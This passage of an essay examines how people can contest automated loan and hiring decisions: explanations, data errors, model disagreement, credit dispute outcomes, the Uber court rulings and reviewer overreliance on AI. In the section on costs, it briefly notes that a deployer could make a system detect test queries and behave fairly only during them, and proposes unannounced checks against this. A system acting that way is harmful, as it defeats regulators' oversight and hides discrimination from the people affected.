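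A right also has to be worth the burden it places on other people. Vredenburgh therefore asks deployers to state the general rules they apply and their reasons for them, rather than give a full account of every decision. People would get free expert help in using that information. Sometimes knowing the general rule is enough. The Australian government looked for overpaid welfare by spreading people's yearly income evenly across the year, which made seasonal workers appear to earn money in fortnights when they had earned none. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct their debt notices without an individual explanation. But knowing the general rule wouldn't help Maria, because her lender's formula was sound and the error was that it counted somebody else's debt as hers.

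One objection to a right to explanation is that human decision-makers are opaque too. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that such a right would demand far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, reports a similar complaint about medicine, where doctors' decisions are often hard to explain. Vredenburgh accepts the comparison and applies the right to human institutions as well. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, adds that lawyers can question a loan officer under oath but can't question a model, and that a model's numerical scores make it unusually easy to test. These replies seem right, and past lack of scrutiny of bank managers is a poor reason to exempt software that repeats the same mistake thousands of times.

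Taylor's other worry is harder to answer. A model might count a short loan history against applicants because it signals careless borrowing, or only because it goes with being poor. The difference matters for fairness, but a model has no motives to examine, so Taylor recommends judging systems by their outcomes instead. This is a good way to find out whether a lender treats groups differently, but Maria could not have discovered the stranger's loan by looking at approval rates. Taylor also admits that it is unclear how well this approach would protect individuals' control over their own lives. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) offers a compromise, in which organisations may use opaque systems to support a decision but not to replace the person who makes it and can explain it.

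Another objection is that most people can't use technical explanations. Huang and Grote cite critics who think that interpreting one correctly takes statistical training and knowledge of the field. Kyle Behm's case supports them. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on an employer's personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognized possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people with the same information but no lawyer in the family would have done nothing. Free expert help would solve this, but somebody would have to fund it, and lenders and employers are generally not required to.

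Some philosophers deny that people have a general right to an explanation. Cordasco et al. argue that an explanation helps people defend themselves only if it is accurate and they can check it. They think that insisting on such explanations would make decisions worse when nobody can state in advance what makes a decision good. Their argument is more convincing for choosing a chief executive than for approving a car loan against a fixed threshold. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a summary from their research group.

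Vredenburgh allows the duty to vary. A single credit refusal usually matters more than a single job rejection, which could justify the American practice of requiring lenders to explain every refusal but employers to justify their decisions only when there is evidence of discrimination. This argument is weaker when hundreds of employers use the same screening software, because one misjudgement can lead to hundreds of rejections.

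### What it means for a decision to be wrong

Someone who contests a decision has to show that it was wrong by some standard. Freiesleben and colleagues compare the decision a lender actually makes with two standards it might have failed to meet:

- The *normatively correct* decision matches the truth. The lender approves a person who would repay and refuses one who wouldn't.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is the one the person's true features warrant. The lender approves if the real probability of repayment, *p(x)*, is above the threshold τ.
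- The *actual* decision depends on the lender's estimate and records. The lender approves if *p̂(x̃)* is above τ.

Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment and refuses 100 applicants whose features give each of them a 60% chance. Every refusal is epistemically correct, but about 60 are normatively incorrect because those applicants would have repaid. Another applicant has a real probability of 85%, but the lender refuses her because the model estimates 75%. This refusal is epistemically incorrect even if she would later have lost her job and defaulted.

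Both standards come from the lender's own policy, so "normative" here doesn't mean morally right. Freiesleben and colleagues chose them because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender will find it hard to reject the argument that it should follow its own rules.

They then define four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds for changing a decision at the top:

| Level | What the person can show | Typical evidence |
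|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision doesn't match the truth about them | A decisive fact the model never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | Their true features warrant a different decision | Wrong data, or disagreement between equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about someone in similar circumstances | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with common sense |
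| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone in similar circumstances | A LIME explanation that conflicts with common sense |

Only normative and epistemic contestability justify changing the decision. The other levels show too little, because nearly every model is wrong about somebody.

### Why an absurd explanation isn't enough

People naturally suspect a decision when the explanation for it makes no sense. Using data on German loan applicants, Freiesleben and colleagues found that a model refused someone a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. If two such similar applications deserve the same answer, the model must be wrong about one of them. But the mistake may be approving the larger loan, in which case the lender should have refused both. The counterfactual therefore shows that the model made a mistake, but not that the applicant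 was wrongly refused.

That reasoning relies on common sense, which is sometimes wrong. For example, a lender can have good reason to treat an 18-year-old differently from an otherwise identical 17-year-old, because the 17-year-old can't legally sign the contract.

LIME, which fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour near one applicant, can reveal that a feature counted in the wrong direction. This proves even less. Freiesleben and colleagues demonstrate it with an invented model that has a single feature, *x*, between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment is equal to *x*, and the threshold is 0.5. The model's estimate is:

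*p̂(x)* = 2*x* if *x* is below 0.5, and 2 − 2*x* otherwise

For an applicant at 0.6, the true probability is 0.6 and the model's estimate is 0.8. The estimate falls as *x* rises, so LIME accurately reports that the model counts a higher *x* against the applicant, when it should count in their favor. Despite these errors, the model correctly approves this applicant and makes the right decision about everyone else within 0.1 of them.

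The *Anchors* method searches for a condition that almost guarantees the model's decision for similar people. An anchor might show that the model refuses nearly everyone who wants a loan lasting more than 31 months. An applicant might reply that substantial savings are enough to justify even a long loan. If so, the model wrongly refuses some people with substantial savings who want long loans.

Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this, too, shows only an error somewhere near the applicant's case. Their argument has a gap, because if savings are a sufficient reason and the applicant has them, the refusal is wrong and nobody needs an anchor to prove it. Their counterexample avoids this problem by using a person the common-sense rule doesn't cover. The real difficulty is finding a rule without exceptions. As they point out, even a very high salary may not justify a loan to someone with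 large debts.

### Wrong data

Suppose the loan that inflated Maria's debt ratio belongs to another woman with the same name. At her true ratio of 10%, Maria scores 520, which is enough for approval under the lender's own formula. To refuse her again, the lender would have to argue that its formula is unreliable, which would cast doubt on its other decisions. An error like this is the strongest ground for reversal that most borrowers could have.

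Maria has to show that the record is wrong and that the correct value would change the decision. If her true ratio were 15%, the error would still be serious, but she would score 510 and the refusal would stand. A letter from the other woman's bank could prove that the record is wrong. To learn whether the decision would change, she needs either the formula or what-if access, which lets her submit the corrected figure and see the result.

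An applicant has to discover an error in her records before she can contest it. Huang and Grote recommend that banks ask applicants to confirm that their records are correct, instead of relying on a counterfactual that may not mention the error. This would be cheaper than generating dozens of counterfactuals, and a bank could do it before making the decision.

### When equally good models disagree

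Many models can predict about equally well overall and still disagree about individuals. Suppose a lender trains 100 equally good models, and 40 of them would approve a particular applicant. Her features warrant only one decision. If they warrant approval, the 60 models that refuse her are wrong. If they warrant refusal, the 40 that approve her are wrong. In either case at least 40% of the models are wrong about her, which Freiesleben and colleagues express as a lower bound:

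probability that the model is wrong about her ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse) = 0.4

This is the probability that a model drawn at random would be wrong about her. It isn't the probability that her refusal was wrong. If her features warrant refusal, the mistaken models are the ones that would have approved her, and the lender was right. The bound also assumes that:

- the lender's data about her are correct;
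- its model is effectively a random draw from those that the same development process could have produced;
- it has no good reason to think that its model is better than the others.

The 100 models are a sample, and small samples make disagreement look rarer than it is. If models were evenly split about someone and the lender trained only two, the two would agree half the time and produce an estimate of zero. The average estimate would be 0.25 instead of the true 0.5. Even a bound of zero wouldn't prove that a decision was right, because models trained on the same misleading data can all make the same mistake.

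Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can justify reversal. A 40–60 split seems a better reason for a careful review than for reversal, since the refusal may well be correct. The bound also does not depend on whether the lender's model approves or refuses the applicant. If 90 of the 100 models would approve her and the lender uses one of the ten that refuse, the bound falls to 0.1, although her complaint has become much stronger. It would be more useful to tell applicants what share of the models would have approved them.

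Why the models disagree also matters. If all their estimates of her chance of repaying fall between 79% and 81% and the threshold is 80%, she is a borderline case. If the estimates run from 50% to 95%, the lender knows very little about her and should collect more information before deciding.

### Facts the model never considered

A decision can be right given every feature in the model and still be wrong about the person. Suppose a lender refuses a freelance translator because of her low past income, but she has just signed a three-year contract at twice her usual pay. The model has no feature for future contracts. Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact like her new contract *overruling evidence* if considering it would change which decision is correct. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts.

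They defend its use with the principle that people should base their beliefs on all available evidence, and offer a proof that more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof works for a lender that requires at least a 50% chance of repayment, but fails for stricter lenders. Imagine 200 applicants who look identical to a lender that requires an 80% chance. 100 are certain to repay, and the other 100 each have a 75% chance. The average is 87.5%, so the lender approves everyone and about 25 people default. If the lender learns who is in which group, it refuses the second group, about 75 of whom would have repaid, so the number of wrong decisions rises from about 25 to about 75.

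The lender is still better off, because a threshold of 80% implies that a default costs four times as much as losing a good borrower. The total cost falls from 100 units to 75. More evidence therefore helps the lender, but it doesn't always help applicants as a group. An applicant whom the lender has already refused has little to lose by offering more evidence.

The lender's model can't show how much a new contract should count, so the translator has to persuade a person, who will know that applicants mention only the facts in their favour. Freiesleben and colleagues think lenders should take such evidence most seriously when the model is inaccurate or uncertain about the applicant.

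People may also need specialist knowledge to recognise overruling evidence. In an example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts chronic fatigue for a man called Yaojun because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual link doesn't apply to him. To argue this, he has to understand diet, anaemia and his own illness.

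### Discrimination as a ground

Freiesleben and colleagues leave discrimination out of their framework, though they accept that people can contest decisions on ethical grounds. This is a large omission for hiring, because a model trained on the results of a biased labour market can give every applicant the decision their features warrant and still discriminate.

An employer rejects Kenji, a job applicant it would have hired had he been white. Huang and Grote argue that someone like him has grounds to demand that the employer revoke the rejection, even if a smaller change would also have got him the job.

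One test may not be enough to find out whether traits such as race and sex affected a decision. An employer's model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if she were a white man. Testing every combination of changes takes three tests for two traits and 31 for five.

The same test result can also be more useful to one person than to another in contesting a decision. Behm could point to earlier jobs in which nobody had complained about his behaviour after his diagnosis. A candidate with the same score but no such record would find it harder to show that the personality test measured something irrelevant to the work.

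A person needs less evidence to get a decision reviewed than to get it overturned. The German borrower's strange counterfactual or a 40–60 split between models should meet Huang and Grote's modest standard for triggering a review. Maria's corrected score would probably be enough by itself to overturn the decision, while an applicant's finding that race changed the result should at least oblige the employer to justify it.

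### Letting people query the model

Huang and Grote propose letting each applicant choose a limited number of queries, with help from a caseworker. They compare the caseworker to a doctor who asks a patient with a headache about life changes the patient hadn't connected with it. Behm knew he had bipolar disorder but may not have realised that it could affect his results on a personality test.

Stewart proposes a more detailed version as part of a set of *evidentiary rights*. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to ask for access and could then submit up to 50 altered applications to the version of the model that made the decision. Any of these results would be grounds for an appeal:

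- a change that shouldn't matter turns a rejection into an acceptance;
- it moves the person by more than 15 percentile points;
- it moves someone already close to the threshold by more than five points;
- at least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination.

The deployer would then have to justify the difference but wouldn't automatically have to reverse the decision. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old applicant scores 0.42 against a threshold of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. This is good evidence that the date matters, though an employer could object that the change also removes 20 years of implied experience. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes shouldn't matter and leaves those disputes to whoever hears the appeal.

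The number of queries a person needs depends on the complaint. Maria needs only one. Fifty may be far too few for a language model that gives different answers to the same CV. If an applicant ran 25 tests under each of two names and got 10 interviews under one and 15 under the other, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal disputes over algorithms. In the disputes that had ended, people who obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, compared with one of 11 for those who didn't. These figures are weak evidence that access wins cases, because lawyers turn down cases they can't prove and people with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence, as Stewart acknowledges. The classification also biases the comparison. Stewart coded all the cases alone and counted borderline ones as having partial access if the people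 suing could make specific, testable claims about the system, which partly depends on how good their case was.

Stewart more usefully lists what can go wrong after a person receives an explanation. The person may have no evidence to test it with, nowhere to submit that evidence, no clear standard for winning, or no remedy after winning. What-if access addresses only the lack of evidence.

### Costs in secrecy, privacy and gaming

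Stewart argues that a limit of 50 queries would stop people from reconstructing a model. This is plausible for a model with hundreds of decision trees. But Stewart's system would return scores, and five scores are enough to copy Maria's formula. Lenders with simple models could instead reveal only whether each altered application passes. That would be enough for Maria, though not for someone trying to measure a small effect of race or age.

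Privacy is another reason to limit the number of queries. Huang and Grote cite research showing that people can sometimes infer sensitive information from counterfactuals. Methods for preventing such inferences require this limit, so better privacy protection leaves applicants with fewer chances to find the evidence they need.

Applicants could also use the answers to make a weak application look stronger. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are best placed to do this, which could increase inequality over time. Stewart replies that American civil rights groups have tested landlords with matched applicants since 1968 despite similar worries. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because testing a landlord reveals little that a future tenant could copy.

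A company deploying a system could also cheat by programming it to recognise common tests and behave fairly only during them, much as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced checks by regulators, using unusual changes, and penalties for treating test queries differently from real applications.

The cost of handling disputes may be manageable if few people file them. Stewart estimates that Americans file about eight million credit report disputes a year (about 4% of the number of consumers with active credit), at a cost of $5 to $10 each. The total is $40 million to $80 million a year. Running a few queries could be similarly cheap, but paying caseworkers and reviewing new evidence would cost much more per person.

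### Whether European law already provides this evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU may already have legal rights to all of this. They read the GDPR's right to express a point of view as a right to submit new evidence, and they think "explanation" can cover what-if access and information about disagreement between models. They also cite the GDPR's recital 71, which calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to correct inaccurate data.

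Some parts of this interpretation are much more certain than others. People can certainly demand a copy of their own data, which is what Maria needs most. A right to submit new facts also follows naturally from a right to be heard, since letting people speak would achieve little if nobody had to consider what they said.

The case for a right to query the model is weaker, because the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment didn't give the customer a general right to verify her explanation. A right to know how many other models would have approved someone is even more doubtful, because it could require a lender to train models it never intended to use, and its main textual support is a recital, which isn't binding.

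Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest may be meaningless without such evidence, and that an organisation unable to provide it should reconsider whether to automate the decision. That is a strong argument for changing the law or choosing simpler models. Until a court adopts their reading, a refused applicant in Europe would do best to ask first for the recorded data, and then for the lender's model's result after any errors are corrected.

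## What happens when people challenge a decision

A challenge to an automated decision can fail before anyone considers whether the decision was right. The affected person has to learn that a model was involved, get the reasons, find an error, file a challenge and have someone review it. A person who wins still needs a remedy, such as the loan or the interview. No study seems to follow refused applicants through all these stages. The best substitute is data on Americans who dispute errors in their credit files.

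### From suspecting an error to a better score

Borrowers get through the first two stages more easily than job applicants, because American lenders have to send reasons for a refusal. In hiring, even New York City's disclosure law has produced few public notices about automated tools. Nobody knows how many people read the notices they receive or act on them.

The later stages are better measured. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 1,001 randomly selected people go through their three credit reports with a trained helper and dispute anything that looked wrong and might affect their scores. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) gives the results:

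| Stage | People | Share of those alleging an error |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged an error that could matter | 262 | 100% |
| A bureau changed at least one report | 206 | 79% |
| Credit score changed | 129 | 49% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 52 | 20% |

Most disputes therefore changed something in the file, but only one in five people ended up in a tier where they might get a cheaper car loan. The FTC didn't track what happened when people applied for credit, so even the last row doesn't count reversed decisions. In the United States, a lender doesn't have to reconsider a refusal after a bureau corrects the file. Maria could ask the bureau to notify any lender that had received her report in the past six months, but she would probably have to apply again.

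These figures are old, since the main study dates from 2012, and they are probably more favourable than the results people get without helpers. They are also an imperfect measure of error. A deletion doesn't prove the entry was false, because bureaus have to delete information they can't verify, and a refusal to change an entry doesn't prove it was true.

A year later, the researchers interviewed 121 people who had at least one disputed item left unchanged. Thirty-seven now accepted that the bureau was right. The other 84 still believed that their reports were wrong, but half of them planned to give up, most often because the error didn't seem important enough, followed by lack of time. Of the 121, 49 said they had received no notice of the result, and 29 of the 56 who remembered a notice said it contained no explanation.

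Of the 202 people whose reports the bureaus had changed, only two found that a deleted item had come back within a year.

### How a bureau investigates a dispute

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, describes the process in unusual detail. Most disputes about loans and other debts went like this:

1. Equifax reduced the dispute to one or two numeric codes, sometimes adding a short note.
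2. It sent the codes and any documents to the *furnisher*, the company that had supplied the disputed information.
3. The furnisher replied with a two-digit code indicating whether the information was accurate or needed changing or deleting.
4. Equifax updated the file, or left it alone, according to that reply.

In the vast majority of cases, Equifax accepted the reply without reviewing it, even if the person had sent documents that contradicted it. In Maria's case, the bank that made the stranger's loan would find a real loan under her name in its records and confirm it. The two-digit reply would leave it no room to explain that the loan belongs to another woman with the same name.

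Sending proof might not have helped her either. Equifax accepted only a narrow range of documents and often rejected reliable ones for details such as a partial account number. Its staff never looked at most of the documents people submitted online. If someone filed more than two disputes about the same item within 90 days, Equifax presumed the later ones were frivolous unless they contained new information.

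Equifax agreed to pay $15 million and change its procedures, without admitting or denying the findings. The findings cover its practice from 2017 until early 2025, and that practice may have improved since.

The number of disputes helps explain the shortcuts. Equifax alone handled about 765,000 a month, or more than nine million a year, so Stewart's estimate of eight million a year for the whole country looks much too low. That estimate supported the case that handling challenges is affordable. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reported in March 2026 that another bureau, TransUnion, had 171 workers for disputes covering 38 million items in 2021, or about 220,000 items per worker. TransUnion says it has since hired more.

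Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado whom ProPublica interviewed, had almost the same problem as Maria. Her file included a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband, and her score had fallen by about 85 points. She disputed the loan twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt. In December 2025 she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she didn't owe the money. TransUnion replied by postcard that it didn't believe the request came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

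### The newest official figures

The credit bureaus don't publish how often ordinary disputes succeed. The newest official figures cover complaints to the CFPB, which forwards them to the companies and records the replies. Most of these complaints come from people who say they have already tried to resolve the problem with the company, so the figures mostly describe second attempts.

According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), people filed about 5.8 million complaints about credit reports and similar files in 2025. Companies reported giving non-monetary relief, such as correcting a report, for 40% of the complaints they received. They closed 51% with only an explanation, and most of the rest with an administrative reply, such as a notice that someone had complained without the consumer's permission. These are percentages of complaints rather than people, since one person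 can complain about several companies.

Complaint outcomes differ sharply between the bureaus. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the customer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate roughly halved by October 2025, while Equifax's didn't fall similarly. One person in Texas reported a fraudulent account to all three, and only Equifax gave relief.

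ProPublica links the falls to the Trump administration's cuts at the CFPB. Equifax is a useful comparison because it was the only one of the three under a new order about disputes. But the CFPB points out that the three bureaus together closed 2.1 million complaints with relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. The agency also found that companies had been using different definitions of "relief", so a change of label could account for some of Experian's fall. The bureaus add that credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge bad entries, send large numbers of baseless complaints. A low success rate among those wouldn't show that the process was failing.

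For these reasons, the 40% figure is a poor estimate of how often a person with a real error gets it corrected. A better estimate would require checking a random sample of disputes against the original records, which nobody outside the bureaus can currently do.

The CFPB now tells people that they must dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining to the CFPB, one of the changes it described on 24 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026). The earlier dispute can be hard to prove. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of people said they had already disputed the problem, but Equifax confirmed this for only about 37% and TransUnion for about 30%. Experian's figure was usually higher than the consumers' own. If the consumers are right, a strict rule would send many of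 them back to a company that has already turned them down.

No comparable figures exist for hiring. Employers don't report how many rejected candidates ask for a review, how many reviews change the result, or how many of those candidates get the job. The CFPB recorded a 120% rise, compared with the monthly average for the previous two years, in complaints about reports other than credit reports. Those reports include background checks for jobs, but the figure doesn't measure rejections by screening software.

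### What a reviewer needs

Human review is supposed to catch errors that a process like Equifax's misses, so the reviewer needs information to compare with the system's output. A loan officer who sees only Maria's score and recorded debt ratio will find no error in the arithmetic and conclude that the refusal was correct. The officer also needs the loan documents and Maria's reply to them. Someone reviewing Sam's rejection needs the original CV, since a summary may repeat the software's mistake.

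The reviewer also needs the authority to change the result, which European regulators and Colorado's new law both require. The reviewer needs enough time to use that authority, too. An employee with a target of 60 reviews an hour has only one minute for each.

A Dutch appeal court examined whether Uber's human review was genuine when it permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber's software used dozens of rules to look for suspicious behaviour, and two members of a risk team then had to agree on the decision. A lower court had accepted this as human involvement in 2021, according to *March 2021*, a case summary by WageIndicator, a foundation that collects information about work.

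On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled differently for three of the drivers, finding that the decisions about them were solely automated and broke Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber said that staff in Cracow had investigated each case, but WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the judges weren't persuaded this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, explains that Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them respond.

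Uber had interviewed the remaining driver before the driver lost the account, which made real human involvement plausible. The court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, so this driver's claim to one failed. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) prefers the broader view that Austria's data protection authority took in 2020, because a model can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes.

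The court ruled on two related cases the same day. In one, drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, asked about their fraud scores, their "earning profiles" and how the company allocated rides, as WageIndicator describes. In the other, drivers asked how Uber matched them with passengers and set fares. The judges granted most of the requests. According to Metikoš, the companies had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight at an aggregate level. Trade secrets didn't justify withholding everything, because the companies could have given a partial account.

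Winning did not bring a quick remedy. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions. The ruling also concerned information rather than reinstatement. An earlier Amsterdam judgment did order Uber to reinstate six drivers and compensate them, according to *Dutch & UK courts order Uber to reinstate ‘robo-fired’ drivers*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU. But the court ruled by default because Uber hadn't put up a defence, so the judgment is a poor guide to the outcome of a contested case.

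### Whether reviewers catch a model's mistakes

Experiments give good reason to doubt that a person with authority and time will notice a model's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations. The candidates' names and memberships suggested they were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured one racial group.

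Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, people chose candidates from each group at equal rates. With biased advice, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026) also cites this result as a warning to HR departments. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant were sometimes influenced by them. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit stereotypes, but much of the effect of the biased advice remained.

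The 90% isn't the share of errors that reviewers would miss, because the researchers had matched the CVs for quality and participants could follow the advice without passing over an obviously better candidate. A recruiter might resist more when the software rejects someone outstanding. The experiment also didn't test whether reviewers act differently when handling an appeal, which gives them a specific reason to look for a mistake.

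Professional experience doesn't seem to stop people from following discriminatory recommendations. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and many wanted guidance on when to override the software.

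A deployer can't show that its reviewers judge decisions accurately by publishing how often they reverse them. Suppose 20 of 100 rejections are wrong. A reviewer who reverses 20 at random will on average correct four mistakes and create 16 new ones. Another reviewer reverses only ten rejections, all of which were wrong. The first reviewer has twice the reversal rate but creates more mistakes than they correct. An employer could measure reviewers properly by mixing in cases with planted errors, such as a CV that the software has recorded incorrectly, and counting how many errors the reviewers find.

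### Do explanations make reviewers more careful?

Showing the reviewer an explanation can make the review worse. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people were more likely to accept an AI's answer when it came with an explanation, whether or not the answer was right. Reviewers can mistake an explanation for evidence that someone has already checked the answer.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found an exception in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Participants solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced blind acceptance when they made the answer much easier to check than to work out alone. Mazes have a single right answer, unlike most hiring decisions, but the result suggests that a useful explanation gives people something they can easily check. A loan officer can compare "Recorded debt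 ratio 40%, including a loan opened in March" with a document, but has nothing to compare a list of Shapley values with.

Explanations can also direct attention to the wrong cases. Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl (2024) asked people to review an AI's guesses of people's occupations from short biographies. When the explanation highlighted gendered words, reviewers overrode more of the guesses that matched gender stereotypes. When it highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job, they accepted more of those guesses, including mistaken ones. Neither kind of explanation helped reviewers tell right guesses from wrong ones. This is a serious problem for hiring, where a model can discriminate through features that look relevant.

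A simpler change is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the model's output. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar ways of slowing people down reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so employers may be reluctant to use them. The extra effort seems worthwhile for appeals because there are far fewer appeals than first decisions.

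### How affected people respond to explanations

An explanation can help people spot unfairness if it shows the unfair factor. Jonathan Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed people predictions about reoffending, some of which would have changed if the defendant's race had been different. Explanations that revealed this made participants more likely to notice the unfair cases. However, real notices rarely contain this information, and the participants were judging other people's cases.

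More often, researchers measure whether a decision *feels* fair. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) gave 267 people an imaginary loan decision. Explanations improved their view of the information they had received, and a chance to contest the decision improved their view of the procedure. Adding human oversight had no detectable effect. Such results can't show whether the participants' trust was deserved, because an inaccurate explanation that sounded reasonable could produce the same improvement. Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that people trusted a nutrition app about equally whether it gave them real explanations or ones that contained no information.

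Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu (2020) found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this effect could be larger than the effect of being told that the algorithm was very biased against some groups. Complaints will therefore come mainly from rejected applicants, including many whom the system judged correctly, while successful applicants have little reason to report a biased system.

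There is much less evidence on whether explanations change people's willingness to appeal. If appeals drop, people with weak cases may have understood the decision, or the explanation may have discouraged people with strong cases. To tell which, an experiment would have to include both groups and count their appeals separately. Asking people how satisfied they are wouldn't be enough, because a poor explanation can also reassure them.

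### Individual and collective challenges

Many errors are out of an individual's reach however good the explanation is. Different routes suit different errors:

| Route | Errors it reaches best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Individual dispute or appeal | Wrong records and missing facts about one person | The person has to notice the error and persist |
| Regulator | Faulty procedures repeated across many cases | Depends on staff, powers and political priorities |
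| Class action | One rule or practice that harmed many people | Slow, and the cases must have enough in common |
| Union or other representative body | Patterns that appear only when people pool their data | Needs funding and willing participants |

Sheppard could show that Equifax had ignored her documents, but only an investigator with access to the company's systems could establish that its staff ignored most documents submitted online. Fixing that practice could help thousands of people who never complained, but to resolve Sheppard's own dispute, someone would still have to find out whose student loan was on her file.

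Regulators can also reduce enforcement. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a law firm's review, reports that the CFPB dropped six enforcement actions on credit reporting but kept its lawsuit against Experian over disputes. According to ProPublica, the CFPB also authorised a case in mid-2024 over TransUnion's handling of disputes but never brought it. *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group NCLC, urges states to make up for weaker federal enforcement.

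Class actions don't depend on an agency's priorities, but courts can exclude many of the people affected. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), TransUnion had compared customers' first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and marked those who matched. Sergio Ramirez discovered this when a car dealer refused to sell to him. His class action covered 8,185 people whom TransUnion had wrongly marked in the same way. The US Supreme Court allowed damages over the misleading reports only for the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to a business during the period in dispute. It found that a false alert that stayed in TransUnion's files had not concretely harmed the others.

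Discrimination cases such as *Mobley v. Workday* need collective evidence for a different reason, because one rejection can't show a difference in acceptance rates between groups. But a class action over a general disparity may not show which members would have got the job under a fair system.

People can use their individual rights to gather evidence for a collective claim. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* summarises the foundation's 2026 Dutch lawsuit on behalf of Uber drivers in seven countries. The foundation alleges that Uber uses unlawful automated decisions to set drivers' pay and allocate rides. It collected data on actual trips through GDPR access requests, and economists at the consultancy Oxera used the data to estimate the effect on earnings. They preliminarily estimated that 48% of drivers in the Dutch data earned less per hour than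 before, losing an average of €7,508 a year. No court has tested that figure, and the drivers whose data the foundation obtained may not be typical. Even so, one driver's records would probably not have been enough to distinguish the effect of Uber's system from an ordinary bad year.

Deployers could make similar use of the appeals they receive. If Sam's review shows that the software misses database experience when a CV lists it in a table, the employer can search for other CVs with the same layout and reconsider those candidates too. That would reach people who didn't know they had anything to appeal.
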